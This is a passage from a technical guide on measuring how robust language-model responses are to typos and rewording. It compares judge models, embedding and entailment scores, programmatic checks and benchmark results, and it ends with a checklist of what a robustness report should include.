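The judge's temperature can matter too. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) used GPT-4o to grade several models at different temperatures. On one set of questions, the models' scores ranged from 3.03 to 8.66, and the ranking was stable. On another set, WikiEval, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 0.3 moved GPT-4o's own answers from fourth place to sixth. Clean and noisy outputs from the same model are usually close in quality, so comparing them is more like the WikiEval case. It makes sense to run the judge at temperature 0 and repeat some comparisons to see whether the verdicts change.

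Judges also differ in how they apply the same instructions. Shomee and colleagues had annotators label whether the sources supported specific details in an answer, then compared those labels with labels from GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B, the model that Wu and colleagues used to compare answers. The table shows how often the labels matched.

| Labels compared | Hazard | Location | Timeline | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
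| Two annotators | 92% | 86% | 52% | 78% |
| Annotator and GPT-4o | 88% | 77% | 45% | 75% |
| Annotator and Qwen3-8B | 88% | 73% | 40% | 59% |

GPT-4o came close to human agreement on intensity, while Qwen3-8B fell well short. Agreement on timelines was poor for both models, but it was also poor among the human annotators. One answer mentioned "the next 30 to 50 years", which appeared in none of the sources. The annotators marked it as supported, GPT-4o marked it as not applicable, and Qwen3-8B marked it as unsupported. Qwen3-8B was arguably right, so low agreement with people doesn't always mean a model is a bad judge. Checking sources is a different task from comparing two responses, so these percentages don't apply directly, but they are a good reason to test a judge on the labelled pairs before relying on it.

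### What each method costs

A test with 200 instructions and five noisy versions of each produces 1,200 responses and 1,000 clean-to-noisy pairs. One run per prompt would require:

| Method | Work |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 1,200 encoder runs |
| Entailment in both directions | 2,000 classifier runs |
| Judge model in both orders | 2,000 judge runs |
| Two human readers per pair | 2,000 readings |

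At three minutes per reading, the last row would take 100 hours. Labelling 100 pairs twice would take 10 hours, so people could realistically check one of the automatic methods.

Judging every pair is feasible with a small model. Wu and colleagues ran tens of millions of comparisons on two graphics processors. Comparing all pairs of outputs for each instruction, rather than only each noisy output with the clean one, would triple the number of comparisons.

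### Constraints that a program can check

A program can check some requirements without judging meaning. It can count words, test whether a data file opens, look for the manager's name, or run code against tests. It can also list the numbers and units in both outputs and flag any that differ, which would catch a change from 5 mg to 50 mg. LANTERN used automatic checks like these, but on altered demands rather than typos.

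Each output passes or fails, so the tester can count four outcomes. Here is an invented result for 200 requests with a word limit:

| | Noisy output passes | Noisy output fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean output passes** | 160 | 20 |
| **Clean output fails** | 10 | 10 |

The pass rate fell from 90% to 85%, but 30 results changed. If noise had no effect, about half of the changes would be from pass to fail and half from fail to pass, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of √30, or about 5.5. The observed difference is 10, so it could be chance.

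These checks are exact and take little compute, but they cover only what someone thought to specify. They also work only if the noise leaves the constraint intact.

### Labelled and open-ended scores in TrustGen

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), which introduced the TrustGen benchmark, scores robustness separately on datasets with labelled answers and on open-ended questions.

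| Model | Annotated | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.63% | 66.15% |
| GLM-4-plus (best on open-ended questions) | Above 92% | 71.35% |

The paper concludes that models are more robust on annotated data. The 26-point gap for GPT-3.5-turbo measures a difference in robustness only if both columns count the same kind of change, which is hard to ensure. With labelled answers, a program can check whether the model still picks the right option. Open-ended responses need a rule for how much two texts may differ, and the choice of rule can change the score substantially. Switching from entailment to a paraphrase classifier changed the score for GPT-4's answers by 18 points.

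Multiple-choice questions also hide some changes. If noise makes a model guess at random on 10% of four-option questions, a quarter of the guesses will match its earlier answers by chance, so 92.5% of its answers will stay the same. On open-ended questions, a random response would almost never match, so about 90% would stay the same.

Sampling probably accounts for more of the gap. According to the paper, some platforms automatically set a temperature above 0, which significantly affects the open-ended results. A model that samples its words can write a different response to an unchanged question, while its choice of A or B is more likely to stay the same. Running the clean questions more than once would measure this effect. If only 70% of the repeated responses counted as equivalent, a score of 66% would mean that the noise lowered the score by four percentage points.

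GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model, scored only about five points below the best one. If noise caused most of the shortfall, we might expect better models to pull further ahead. Something that affects every model, such as sampling or a strict scoring rule, would produce a narrow range like this. The two columns are therefore weak evidence that typos do more harm to open-ended responses. They also aren't comparable with TrustLLM's score of 97.42 for ChatGPT, because that score is an average cosine multiplied by 100.

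### Changing the request on purpose

A score that stays high when typos are added is reassuring only if it falls when the request itself changes. Shomee and colleagues tested both rewording and changes to the request in their work on natural hazards. For example, a question about wildfires in San Diego might become one about hurricanes in Miami.

Judged on rewording alone, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 looked almost equally robust. GPT-4o's answers had an average consistency of 0.89 whether GPT-4o or Qwen3-8B evaluated them, while Gemini's averaged 0.87 and 0.86 respectively. When the hazard or place changed, consistency dropped noticeably for both models, as it should, but it dropped less for Gemini. Shomee and colleagues suggest that Gemini's answers were more generic, so they still applied after the details changed.

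The control tests the whole system, including its search for documents. The system retrieves five research abstracts for each question, and it retrieves different ones for a question about hurricanes than for a question about wildfires. The answers could therefore change because the abstracts changed, even if the wording of the question had little direct effect on the model's output. Rewording a question can also change the search results, which may explain some of the distance from 1.

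Changing a name also moves a response's embedding, even when the advice stays the same, as when a stock answer says "Miami" instead of "San Diego". For a separate measure of relevance, Shomee and colleagues replace terms such as the type of hazard with placeholders. A tester could do the same to both responses before comparing them, so that only changes in the advice affect the score.

For a general robustness test, the control might work like this:

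1. Make one altered version of each clean instruction that should clearly change the response, such as "wedding" for "retirement".
2. Make another with a small but important change, such as "three years" for "thirty years".
3. Run both and compare the responses with the clean output, using the same score as for the typos.

If the average score is 0.86 for typos, 0.45 for the large change and 0.85 for the small one, the score detects a different subject but not a wrong detail. Reading a few responses to the small change shows why. If they still mention thirty years, the model did not follow the change, but if they correctly give three, the encoder or judge did not detect it.

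### What to report

IBM's July 2025 documentation, *Natural Robustness metric*, is inconsistent about whether a high score means a robust model. The formula divides the number of perturbations that changed the response by the total number of perturbations, so a model that changed its response to 5 of 50 perturbed inputs scores 0.1. But the page describes scores near 1.0 as robust and scores near 0.0 as sensitive to minor changes, so a reader would mistake this fairly stable model for a fragile one. Either the formula should count unchanged responses, or the interpretation is reversed. IBM also samples five records by default, which is far too few for comparing models.

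A report on a robustness test should include:

- **Direction and formula:** whether a higher score means more or less robust, with one worked example, and how partial matches count.
- **Instructions:** how many there were, from which tasks, and how many had noisy versions removed because the meaning had changed.
- **Noise:** the kinds, the share of words and letters altered, the seed, and the number of versions per instruction.
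- **Model settings:** the exact version, dates, temperature, system prompt and number of runs.
- **Encoder:** its name and version, and how many responses exceeded its length limit.
- **Averages:** clean-to-noisy similarity, the repeat-run baseline and the unrelated-pair baseline, each with an interval based on whole instructions.
- **Worst cases:** the average of the lowest scores, with a few of the output pairs printed in full.
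- **Human labels:** the definition of equivalence, the number of pairs, and how often the readers agreed.
- **Threshold:** how the tester chose it, with the rates of false alarms and missed changes on pairs that played no part in the choice.
- **Judge or classifier:** its version, temperature and full prompt, how often the order of the responses changed its verdict, and its agreement with the human labels.
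- **Control:** the score when the request changed on purpose.
- **Separate counts:** refusals, clarifying questions and broken constraints, for clean and noisy instructions alike.
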